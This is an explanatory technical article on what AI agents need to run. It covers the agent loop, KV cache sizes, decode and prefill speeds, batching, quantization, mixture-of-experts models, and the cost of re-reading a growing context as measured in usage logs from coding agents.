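# The resource requirements of AI agents: language models, memory systems and tools

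## What an AI agent consists of and what it runs on

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model, a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The model does nothing else on its own, so the agent surrounds it with ordinary software that can act on its output. When the output contains a command, the software runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when the model produces an answer with no command.

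The word "agent" is older than language models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, who meant any system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. The paper treats feedback as the defining property: an agent changes what it does in response to new observations, unlike a single model call or a fixed script. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its guide *Building effective agents*. It calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the order of the model calls in advance, and an agent if the model's output determines what happens next. This affects resource planning because nobody knows beforehand how many calls an agent will make.

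Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*. It builds the model's input, runs the commands, keeps records and decides when to stop. Guo and colleagues divide it into six components, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats them all as one job: giving the model exactly the text it needs at every step. For counting resources, it is enough to divide the agent into four parts: a model that needs specialised processors, tools that mostly need ordinary ones, a memory system that needs storage, and a harness that connects them and usually needs few resources itself.

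### A failing test, call by call

A software test is a small program that checks whether another program behaves as it should. Suppose three tests of a project's login code fail, and a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is the file with that code. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, follows this request through four model calls:

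| Model call | What the model outputs | What the harness does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A command to run the tests | Runs them and collects the output: three failures |
| 2 | Requests to read auth.ts and its test file | Returns the contents of both files |
| 3 | An edit to auth.ts and a command to run the tests again | Changes the file and runs the tests: all three pass |
| 4 | A sentence reporting the repair, with no command | Shows it to the developer and stops |

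The harness and the tools commonly run on the developer's laptop, while the model runs in a data centre on accelerators, which are processors (mostly GPUs) that do very many multiplications at once. Text passes between the laptop and the data centre over the network. A small enough model can run on the laptop instead, and the tools can run on a rented server.

Before the first call, the harness assembles the input. Models work on *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The *context* is all the tokens the model receives in one call, and it is far longer than the six words the developer typed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the first call of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, a description of every tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current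 folder, and finally the user's message. Assembling this takes the laptop a few file reads and a moment of processor time. The heavier computation comes afterwards, when the model has to process all those tokens.

Some of the text comes from the *memory system*, software that stores information outside the context and retrieves parts of it later. In Claude Code it can be very simple. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness starts each session by loading a file of project instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a file of notes from earlier sessions. Other agents keep databases. A common method for larger stores is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which searches the stored text for relevant passages and places them in the context. The memory system uses storage and some processor time for searching, and the text it retrieves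 takes up tokens.

The context then goes to the data centre, where the model runs. Running a trained model is called *inference*, and each call has two phases.

In the first phase, *prefill*, the model processes the input tokens together. For each token, every attention layer (a layer that relates tokens to one another) computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys of earlier tokens to determine which of them are relevant, and takes information from those tokens' values. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they do not change when more text follows. The server can therefore keep them in a store called the *KV cache*.

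In the second phase, *decode*, the model produces output tokens one at a time. For each one, it reads the accumulated KV cache and adds one new entry per layer (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*). It also has to read its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, again. The accelerator's computing speed typically limits prefill, while the speed at which it reads memory typically limits decode (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*). During both phases, the accelerator's memory has to hold the parameters and the part of the KV cache in use.

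In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran agents on an 8-billion-parameter model using a rented server with one accelerator (with 40 gigabytes of its own memory), 12 virtual processors and 85 gigabytes of ordinary memory. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they rented a server with eight such accelerators.

The first call returns a short output with the name of a tool and the command to run the tests. Nothing has run yet. The harness reads the output, checks whether the user's settings allow the command and, if they do, runs it, ideally in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin explains that the one in Codex applies only to the agent's own command tool, and that tools the user has connected from outside must supply their own protection.

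Running the tests takes ordinary processors, memory, disk and time, in amounts that depend on the project rather than on the model. A test suite that runs for an hour can add as many tokens to the context as one that runs for a second. While the tests run, the accelerator has no work to do for this agent, and the provider has to decide what to do with the agent's KV cache. It can leave the cache in the accelerator's memory, where space is scarce, move it to ordinary memory or a solid-state drive and load it back later, or delete it and compute it again.

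When the tests finish, the harness appends their output to the context and makes the second call. The model retains nothing from the first call, so its input must again include the whole history: instructions, tool descriptions, request, command and result. Because the new context begins with the exact text of the old one, the server can reuse the KV cache for that part and run prefill only on the tokens added at the end. This is called *prefix caching*, and it works only while the beginning stays identical. If the harness changes the list of tools halfway through a task, for instance, the server has to process the text again from the first change onward.

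The second and third calls follow the same pattern with other tools. Reading the two files from disk is quick, but a large file can add thousands of tokens to the context, and every later call includes them. Before the edit, Claude Code saves a copy of the file so that the developer can undo the change. It also writes each message and tool result to a log on the laptop, so storage use grows as the work continues.

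The fourth output contains no command, so the loop ends. The harness reports how many tokens the task used and their estimated cost. A developer who uses a provider's model typically pays by the token or by subscription, while one who runs the model at home pays for the machine and its electricity. Using a provider's model also takes electricity for the accelerators, laptop and network equipment, but most of that cost is included in the provider's price and not shown separately.

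Anthropic lets developers cap the number of tool rounds or the money an agent spends, but sets neither limit by default. A cap guards against a runaway loop, but it can also waste the money already spent by ending a run before the task is done. With a limit of two rounds, the agent in the example would have run the tests, read the files and stopped just before the edit.

### Steps, requests and sessions

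Companies that make agents use the word "turn" differently. GitHub uses it for one pass through the loop, meaning one model call and its consequences, and Anthropic's usage is close to that. Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Figures given "per turn" can therefore cover very different amounts of work.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate, clearer terms. A *step* is one model call and the tool calls it produces. A *request* is one task from the user, such as repairing the failing test, and consists of one or more steps. A *session* is a conversation of one or more requests, and each request inherits the context built up by the earlier ones. The repair of auth.ts was one request of four steps. If the developer then asks for a new login option in the same session, the first step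 of that request starts with the old test output and both files already in its context.

Every model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output combined. When the context nears this limit, the harness uses *compaction*, which means it replaces the long context with a summary and continues from there. Details from early in the session may be lost. A new session starts with nothing from the old conversation except what the memory system carries over.

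### The same problem in a chat window

The developer could instead have pasted the error message and the file into a chatbot and asked what was wrong. That takes one prefill and one decode, and the answer may well be correct. But she then has to edit the file and run the tests herself, and paste in the new error if they still fail. She does the work of the harness, and her laptop does the work of the tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the single answer as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call its model once and take no outside action. In practice the border between chatbots and agents is blurry, since a chatbot that searches the web before it answers is already a small agent.

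An agent does work that the developer would otherwise do, so it uses more resources, including more model calls. In logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, an average request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. These figures are a rough guide to what other people's agents do, because a minority of very long requests raises the averages and the developers were using the agents for research work.

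The calls also differ in how much text the model receives and writes. In a chat, as He and colleagues point out, the user usually adds a short message and the model writes a longer reply. In an agent's session, a tool often returns a long output and the model replies with a brief command. As a result, much of the model's computation goes to processing input, including text it has already processed. A chatbot that only writes text also needs no sandbox, copies of files or processor time for tests.

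Anthropic advises developers not to build an agent where a simpler system would do. Agents often take more time and money in exchange for better results, and many applications need only one model call with the right passages and examples in the context. The failing test is a good case for an agent because the tests show clearly whether the agent has succeeded, and nobody could have known in advance which files it needed to read.

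### Training the model and running the agent

Nothing in the example changed the model's parameters. Even the notes that the memory system saves are only text that a later call will process. Training sets the parameters beforehand, by running the model over very large amounts of text and other material and adjusting its parameters little by little. The developer pays for training a model once, however many people use it afterwards, but the cost of running it recurs with every token. People who run an agent through a provider contribute to the training cost only through the price they pay, and those who download an *open-weight model*, one with published parameters, may contribute nothing.

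The training run that produces a finished model is only the last step of a long process of experiments, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains. Running models also takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that serving users took about half of the computing power OpenAI used in 2025, and research and training took the rest.

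Training and inference overlap a little. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, the model has to produce many attempts, so this part of training consists largely of inference. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, inference adds the problem of latency, the time that someone waits for an answer. Latency especially affects agents, because an agent cannot begin one step until the tools used in the previous step have returned their results.

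Once a model exists, its users can reduce only the running costs. It is not obvious which part of the agent to start with, because a slow test suite or a large memory store may matter more than the accelerator for some tasks. A *small language model*, with up to about 10 billion parameters, needs less accelerator memory, and so does any model after *quantization*, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. Caching avoids repeated work. But a weaker model may need more steps or fail at the task, which would cancel out the saving per call.

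If the model, memory and tools all become small enough, the whole agent fits on a laptop or a phone. Such a *minimal-resource agent* would cost its owner little beyond the device and its electricity. It would also work without a cloud provider, which could otherwise see its requests, refuse them or switch it off.

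## What one call to a language model requires

Whether a machine can run a model, and how fast, depends mostly on a few published specifications: the model's parameter count, the number of bits per parameter, the layout of its attention layers, and the size and read speed of the machine's memory. Two older Meta models, Llama-2-70B (70 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), make good worked examples because their dimensions are public and their design is simple.

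### Weights and computation

A model's parameters, also called weights, take up memory equal to their number times the bytes used for each. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B takes 16 GB and Llama-2-70B takes 140 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre accelerator, has 80 GB of memory, so Llama-2-70B needs at least two just to hold its weights.

For every token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. This takes about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token for Llama-3.1-8B. Attention requires more operations because the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones. The formulas in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) give about 524,000 additional operations for every earlier token in a model with these dimensions. At a context of about 31,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations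 as the weights do.

Agents often go well past that length. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found in the logs of a Microsoft research agent that the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth model call. Prefill of 68,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 2.3 quadrillion operations, slightly more than half of them for attention. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so this takes at least 2.3 seconds, and real servers run somewhat below the maximum speed. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) estimated from measurements on an older accelerator, the A100, that prefill reached 74 to 85 percent of that chip's maximum. At the same percentage, the H100 would take about three seconds.

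### The size of the KV cache

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which relate tokens to one another in parallel. For every token, each key-value head stores one key and one value, and both are lists of the same length, called the head dimension. Each new token therefore adds this many bytes to the cache:

2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × head dimension × bytes per number

Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 68,000 tokens takes about 22 GB on top of the 140 GB for the weights, and a second user with a context of that length needs another 22 GB. Arya and colleagues used Llama-2-70B's layout as a stand-in for Microsoft's production models, whose dimensions are confidential.

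Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and the same 8 heads and head dimension, so its cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, about 60,000 times the size of the token itself. At 119,000 tokens the cache reaches 15.6 GB, nearly as much as the model's 16-bit weights. A 24 GB graphics card can load the model with room to spare, but it runs out of memory once an agent has worked for long enough.

### Why output takes longer than input

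Decode reads the weights and the KV cache again for every token, so an accelerator's maximum tokens per second is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) divided by the bytes it reads per token. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second. With Llama-3.1-8B and a short context, it reads 16 GB per token, so it can produce at most 209 tokens per second for one user.

The chip's arithmetic speed alone would allow about 60,000 tokens per second. Singh calculates that an H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but decode for a single user needs only about one operation per byte, so more than 99 percent of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. Prefill avoids this because the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for thousands of input tokens.

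A long context slows decode further. At 68,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's cache adds 8.9 GB to the data read for each token, which lowers the maximum speed from 209 tokens per second to 134. Fortuna and colleagues estimate that servers achieve about 70 percent of the maximum bandwidth in practice, which would reduce the speed to about 94 tokens per second. At that speed, a 300-token command takes just over three seconds, about as long as prefill takes for the entire context.

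### Serving many users at once

A provider can use the spare computing capacity by running many conversations together in a *batch*. The server reads the weights once per step and produces one token for each conversation. If seven users with contexts of 1,000 tokens share Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, they get 6.7 times as many tokens in total as one user would, and each gets them almost as fast as a single user. The provider's cost per token falls accordingly. Fortuna and colleagues measured an A100's energy use at batch sizes from 2 to 256 and found that the energy per output token fell almost in inverse proportion to the batch size, then levelled off.

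It levels off because users share the weights but not their KV caches. Attention during decode therefore stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If the seven users are running agents with 68,000 tokens of context each, their caches take 62 GB. Together with the weights, that makes 78 GB to read at each step, which nearly fills the H100 and leaves no room for an eighth user. The seven users together get only 2.2 times as many tokens per second as one user would alone, and each gets at most 43 per second instead of 134.

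Singh calculates the context length at which the caches account for more of the reading than the weights do. For Llama-3-70B, which has the same cache layout as Llama-2-70B, it is 427,000 tokens with one user, 13,400 with 32 users and 1,700 with 256. An agent on a busy server passes 1,700 tokens almost immediately. Batching therefore greatly reduces the reading per user for short chats, but helps much less for agents with long contexts.

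The number of conversations that fit also depends on how the server allocates memory. Older software reserved space for the longest context a conversation might reach, which wasted 60 to 80 percent of the cache memory, according to figures Singh cites. Current servers waste less than 4 percent because they use *paging*, which allocates memory in blocks of typically 16 tokens as the cache grows.

### Models that use a few of their weights at a time

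The largest open-weight models reduce computation with a design called *mixture of experts*. Most of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and picks 16 of 896 experts, according to the company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor, K3.1 Pro, as a further-trained version of the same model. Both use about 104 billion parameters per token, under 4 percent of the total. The rest must still be in memory, because the next token may use any of them.

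DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has taken this approach further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 748 billion parameters that uses 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. The table compares the two designs with a model that uses all its weights for every token. The memory figures are calculated from the parameter counts and exclude the KV cache.

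| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per output token | Operations per output token, without attention | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion | 1.5 TB | 374 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

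DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does about as much arithmetic with its weights per input token as Llama-3.1-8B, but it needs 93 times as much memory. It is therefore much better suited to a data centre, where thousands of users share one copy, than to a laptop.

Batching saves less reading in a model with experts, because different tokens need different experts. If K3's router spread its choices evenly, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 68 percent of the experts in each layer. The server would have to read 38 times as many expert weights as for a single token, so each token's share of the reading would fall by only 40 percent. With 1,000 tokens in the batch, the server would read practically every expert, and each token's share would fall by 94 percent. A provider therefore needs a lot of traffic to run such a model cheaply.

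### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantization reduces both the memory a model takes and the bytes the accelerator reads per token. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves both, and using 4 bits halves them again. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantized formats usually give each small group of weights a common scaling factor. Kimi K3 uses groups of 32, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, an overview of the model's configuration. Its attention layers and some other parts are not in the 4-bit format, so the actual model is somewhat larger than 1.4 TB.

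The speedup from 4-bit weights depends on how much else the accelerator has to read. With a short context, they could make Llama-3.1-8B decode almost four times as fast. With 119,000 tokens of context, decoding would be only 1.6 times as fast, because the accelerator still reads 15.6 GB of cache for each new token. At that length, 4-bit weights reduce the memory needed from 31.7 GB to 19.6 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card.

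Servers can also quantize the cache. Singh calculates that a 4-bit cache would speed up Llama-3-70B by a factor of 1.21 for one user with about 128,000 tokens of context, when most of the data read from memory is still weights. By the same formula, the factor would be about 3.1 for a batch of 32 such users.

Rounding loses information, and how much this lowers quality depends on the method. Singh reviews published results for the cache and finds that quality falls faster below 4 bits if the method treats all numbers alike. Keys are harder to compress than values because a few positions in them hold very large numbers. KVQuant, which stores such outliers separately, compressed the cache to 3 bits while perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by less than 0.1. At 2 bits, it lost a modest amount of quality, which varied with the task. These results do not apply to weights,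 where a rounding error affects every token the model processes.

Moonshot simulated 4-bit rounding of the weights during the later stages of K3's training so that the model could adjust to it. People who download the 4-bit version get the model in the form it was trained for. A 16-bit model that someone quantizes after training may not have had this adjustment, so it is worth testing on the agent's own tasks. A small drop in quality per call can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because later steps build on earlier mistakes.

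### Attention that stores or reads less

The Llama models above already use *grouped-query attention* to reduce the size of the cache. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads, which compare each new token with the earlier ones, but only 8 key-value heads, so every four query heads share the same stored keys and values. The older CodeLlama-7B stores separate keys and values for every query head. *PackKV* (2025) reports that CodeLlama-7B's cache takes 50 GB for 100,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B would need 13 GB.

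The amount of memory a model uses per token can matter more than the model's size. Fortuna and colleagues calculated how many ten-agent teams one accelerator could hold in memory. It could hold 87 teams with Qwen2.5-7B, which stores 56 kilobytes per token, but only seven with OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size that stores 512 kilobytes per token.

*Sparse attention* lets the model skip most of the context when it produces a token. A first pass that takes little compute scores the earlier cache entries, and the attention layer then reads only those with the highest scores. On its own, this saves reading time but not memory, because any entry may be needed later. DeepSeek's recent models also compress the entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a context of one million tokens, the cache takes about 2 percent of the memory that a common grouped-query design needs at 16 bits. The same reduction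 would shrink Llama-2-70B's cache at that length from 328 GB to under 7 GB.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also saves memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several layers, which the server stores at 4-bit precision. The model computes the long-range cache for its second 20 layers from the output of the first 20, so most input tokens can skip much of the second half. As a result, it uses half as many parameters for an input token as for an output token.

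In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 uses *linear attention*, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. Such a summary cannot preserve every detail of a long context, and the other 24 layers keep full attention, with compressed keys and values. These take about 28 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists. A million tokens would take about 28 GB, less than a tenth of what Llama-2-70B would need, although K3 has 40 times as many parameters. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese news site ITHome, that K3.1 Pro replaces some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones. It also ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on people's real agent sessions, according to the article, so these savings are at least compatible with good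 results on long tasks.

A server can also shrink the cache of an existing model by deleting entries that seem unimportant. Singh notes that one such method, SnapKV, nearly matches the full cache's accuracy on long-context tests while keeping about a quarter of the entries. But the server cannot recover deleted entries, and accuracy can drop suddenly on tasks that depend on an arbitrary earlier detail. This is a risk for agents, which may need a file name or an error message from fifty steps earlier.

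### Guessing several tokens ahead

*Speculative decoding* uses idle computing capacity to speed up a single conversation. A small draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens, say four. The large model then checks all four in one pass, much as it would process input, so it fetches its weights only once. If only the first three pass, the server keeps them and takes the fourth from the large model, producing four tokens for one reading of the large model's weights. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the output is statistically the same as if the large model had worked alone.

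The speed-up depends on how often the guesses are right. For agents they should be right fairly often, because much of an agent's output is predictable, such as the fixed format of a command or lines of code copied from a file. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, which hardly matters with one user but does matter in a large batch, where the arithmetic units have less idle time. With a mixture-of-experts model, the extra tokens may also need extra experts. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on the model of that name, mentions that Moonshot trained a draft model for it during the last stage of training.

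### What current open models run on

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them. It says serving becomes more efficient when more accelerators can exchange data quickly, which fits the arithmetic of experts and batches above. Memory alone does not explain the number, since eight of Nvidia's B200s, with 192 GB each, could hold the 1.4 TB of weights, though with little or no room left for caches. K3 can also run on smaller installations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page in Dell's catalogue, lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators as compatible.

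Speed is another reason to use several accelerators. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page of measurements by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model's output speed as 77 tokens per second. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB, so generating 77 tokens per second without speculative decoding means reading at least 4 TB of weights per second. One H100 could not read weights that fast even if the model fitted on it.

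At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need at least five H100s, or two B200s with almost no memory to spare. Smaller models need far less memory. Fortuna and colleagues tested which devices could load 16 open-weight models, whose weights ranged from 5.7 to 50.3 GB. A device with 8 GB of memory could load only two of them, one with 24 GB could load every model whose weights took up to 16 GB, and one with 64 GB could load all 16, including two models of about 70 billion parameters at 4 bits. These figures cover only loading the weights, and an agent's context needs additional memory.

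The same arithmetic gives a first estimate for a laptop. If its memory delivers 100 GB per second, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can produce at most 25 tokens per second with a short context. With 119,000 tokens of context in a 16-bit cache, the limit falls to about five tokens per second, so generating a 300-token command takes at least about a minute.

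## How a growing context is re-read, cached and stored

Each time an agent calls its model, the harness sends the whole history again. Over a long task, the model therefore receives far more text in total than its context holds at any one time, most of which it has already processed. Providers can avoid most of the repeated computation by keeping the KV cache between calls. But the caches take up a lot of memory, and they have to be stored while tools run and users think.

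### Total input over many steps

Suppose that the first call of a task has S tokens of input, and that every step adds a tokens, made up of the model's command and the tool's result. The second call then reads S + a tokens, the third reads S + 2a, and call number n reads S + (n − 1)a. Added together, n steps read

nS + a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows with the square of that number. In a long task the second term is much larger, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the amount the agent reads.

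With S = 10,000, a = 1,800 and 50 steps, the two terms are 500,000 and 2,205,000. The model reads about 2.7 million tokens in total, although the last call has only 98,200 tokens of input.

Growth of 1,800 tokens per step is realistic for coding agents. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, steps that lengthened the context added 1,719 tokens on average in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. Growth is less regular in practice. In the Microsoft research agent that Arya and colleagues studied, the median context grew by about 3,100 tokens per call over the first ten calls and by about 1,400 per call over the next 19. The agent also shortened its context at least once in 91 percent of sessions with more than one call. When an agent shortens its context, the formula applies separately to each stretch between cuts.

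Even minor jobs add up to a lot of work when they are repeated. For example, the server has to split the text into tokens before the model can run. *TokTier* (2026) points out that if the server does this from scratch at every call, the total work also grows with the square of the session's length. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the context at a median step was 132 times as long as the newly added text.

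### The price of repeated input

Prefix caching removes most of the repeated prefill. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) measured the difference for an 8-billion-parameter model on one AMD accelerator. With 21,600 tokens of context, prefill took about 2 seconds when the server had lost the cache and about 0.15 seconds when it had kept it. The difference grows as the session gets longer.

Reading from the cache still takes memory and time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the median output speed in Codex fell from about 74 tokens per second at 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 at 185,000.

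Providers therefore charge for cached input, but at a discount. In June 2026, a million tokens on Anthropic's Opus models cost $5 as new input, $0.50 as cached input and $25 as output. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same input prices, but its output cost $30. Anthropic charged $6.25 per million tokens, instead of $5, for new input that it stored in the cache for five minutes. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites price lists in which cached input cost between a tenth and a fortieth of the normal price in October.

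In the 50-step example, the model reads 98,200 new tokens and 2,606,800 repeated ones. If repeated tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the total cost is the same as for 358,880 new tokens, about 7.5 times lower than without caching. At Opus prices, the input would cost $1.79 instead of $13.53, or $1.92 with Anthropic's charge for storing tokens. If repeated tokens cost a fortieth as much, the bill would be 16.6 times lower than without caching.

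The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks, with repeats at a tenth of the price and no storage charge.

| Steps | Input of the last call | Total input | Bill with caching, in new tokens | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26,200 | 181,000 | 42,000 | 4.3-fold |
| 50 | 98,200 | 2.7 million | 359,000 | 7.5-fold |
| 100 | 188,200 | 9.9 million | 1.2 million | 8.5-fold |
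| 200 | 368,200 | 37.8 million | 4.1 million | 9.2-fold |

The reduction approaches a factor of ten but never exceeds it, and the bill still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. From the eighteenth step onward, the repeated input, even at a tenth of the price, costs more in total than all the new input.

### Usage logs from coding agents

Zhu and colleagues' logs, which cover 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026, fit this arithmetic well. Steps read a median of 119,000 tokens from the cache and a median of 875 new tokens, and produced a median of 214 output tokens. Overall, 95.7 percent of the input came from the cache.

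At June list prices, cached input still made up 59.5 percent of the cost, new input 29.2 percent and output 11.2 percent. An output token of an Opus model costs 50 times as much as a cached input token, but the agents wrote so few that output was the smallest share of the cost. Asking a coding agent for shorter answers will therefore save little money.

The average session cost $9.70 and the median one $0.61, while one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. This spread is less surprising when costs grow with the square of a session's length, because a session with ten times as many steps can cost almost a hundred times as much. These figures are estimates at list prices, so developers with a subscription may have paid less.

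The share of cached input was even higher in one company's records of its own Claude Code use. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the average call had about 480,000 tokens of input, and that 99.3 percent of all input came from the cache. Caching cut the cost by 88.6 percent, close to the 90 percent limit for a tenfold discount. When the company ran an open-weight model on its own server, 86.4 percent of the input came from the cache.

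Much broader data come from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 761 million model calls that 3.2 million users' agents made in one week of June 2026. The median call had 68,000 input tokens, 247 output tokens and 63,000 tokens read from the cache. The contexts are shorter than in Zhu and colleagues' logs, perhaps because those logs come from researchers who use agents heavily. On average, conversation history made up 48 percent of the input, tool calls 28 percent, and the fixed system prompt, which contains the general instructions, only 14 percent. Shortening the system prompt would therefore help less than shortening what accumulates during the session.

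Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies of ordinary text requests in which the median input was 750 tokens. A Copilot call has about 90 times as much input, and the median session has 15 calls. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, but by that estimate a session's total input is more than a thousand times that of a single text request.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared tokens directly and reached a similar figure. The study ran eight models from 2025 four times each on 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single answer to a code reasoning question. If each step adds a similar amount of text, the total input grows quadratically, though the paper calls the growth exponential.

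The thousandfold difference is between whole tasks, and the agents' tasks were much larger because a chatbot leaves most of the work to the user. Costs should also differ less than token counts, because most of the agents' tokens are repeats, which are cheap.

Some of the extra reading is also wasteful. Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same problem and found that the expensive runs more often viewed and edited the same files again, but were no more likely to succeed than moderately priced ones. Each repeated view adds another copy of the file to the context.

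### Pauses and lost caches

While an agent works on its own, the server usually still has the cache from the previous step. In Copilot, an average of about 90 percent of the input came from the cache on calls within a user's request, but only 55 percent on the first call after a new message from the user. The length of the user's pause explains much of the difference. If the user replied within two minutes, the median share from the cache was at least 95 percent. It fell to about 70 percent for pauses of two to ten minutes, and to almost nothing for longer ones.

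This pattern suggests that the servers delete caches after a few minutes without use. A developer who returns from lunch to the 98,200-token context in the example then pays about $0.49, instead of $0.05, for the model to read it again.

Changing models is worse for the cache, because one model cannot use another's keys and values. Switches occurred in about 6 percent of Copilot sessions, mostly in response to errors or rate limits. After a switch, only 8 percent of the input came from the cache. Switching to a cheaper model therefore saves money only if the savings on later calls exceed the cost of processing the whole context once at full price.

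Zhu and colleagues estimate that only 19 percent of the tokens the servers processed as new were actually new to the session. Most of the rest had been cached at some point. Even so, keeping every cache through every user pause would have reduced the developers' total cost by at most 12.8 percent.

That saving requires the provider to keep the caches of paused sessions in memory. Zhu and colleagues used the pauses in their logs to calculate the effect of different limits on how long these caches are kept. With a one-minute limit, 85 percent of the input would come from the cache, and the caches of paused sessions would take up 0.74 times as much space as those in active use. The figures would be about 94 percent and 1.9 times with a five-minute limit, and 98.6 percent and five times with a one-hour limit.

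### Storing caches between steps

Arya and colleagues calculated how much memory a large service needs for this. Their data cover 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 products. Most of their storage results concern Deep Research, an agent that searches company documents and similar sources over many steps.

If the model's cache is laid out like Llama-2-70B's, the cache of a median Deep Research session peaks at about 28 GB. One session in a hundred needs 88 GB or more, which exceeds the 80 GB of an H100 even before the model's weights are loaded. If Microsoft kept every session's cache from its first call to its last, it would need 501.8 TB at the busiest moment, when 11,358 sessions were open. This would fill the memory of more than 6,000 H100s. The model would be working for only 5.6 percent of the time the caches were kept.

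The storage needed depends heavily on the model. With Kimi K3's more compact layout of about 28 kilobytes per token, the same sessions would need roughly 43 TB. The percentage of idle time would not change.

Workloads other than agents also have this problem. Microsoft's Enterprise Chat has smaller sessions, but about 349,000 of them can be open at once. Keeping all their caches would take an estimated 9,749 TB, almost 20 times as much as Deep Research needs.

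Deleting idle caches is the simplest remedy. In Deep Research, pauses between user requests made up only 7 percent of the gaps between calls but 93 percent of the idle time, so deleting caches during the longest pauses frees a lot of memory and affects few calls. Deleting caches that have been idle for an hour reduces the memory needed from 501.8 TB to 140.8 TB, while the share of calls that have to reprocess their whole context rises only from 4.07 to 4.53 percent.

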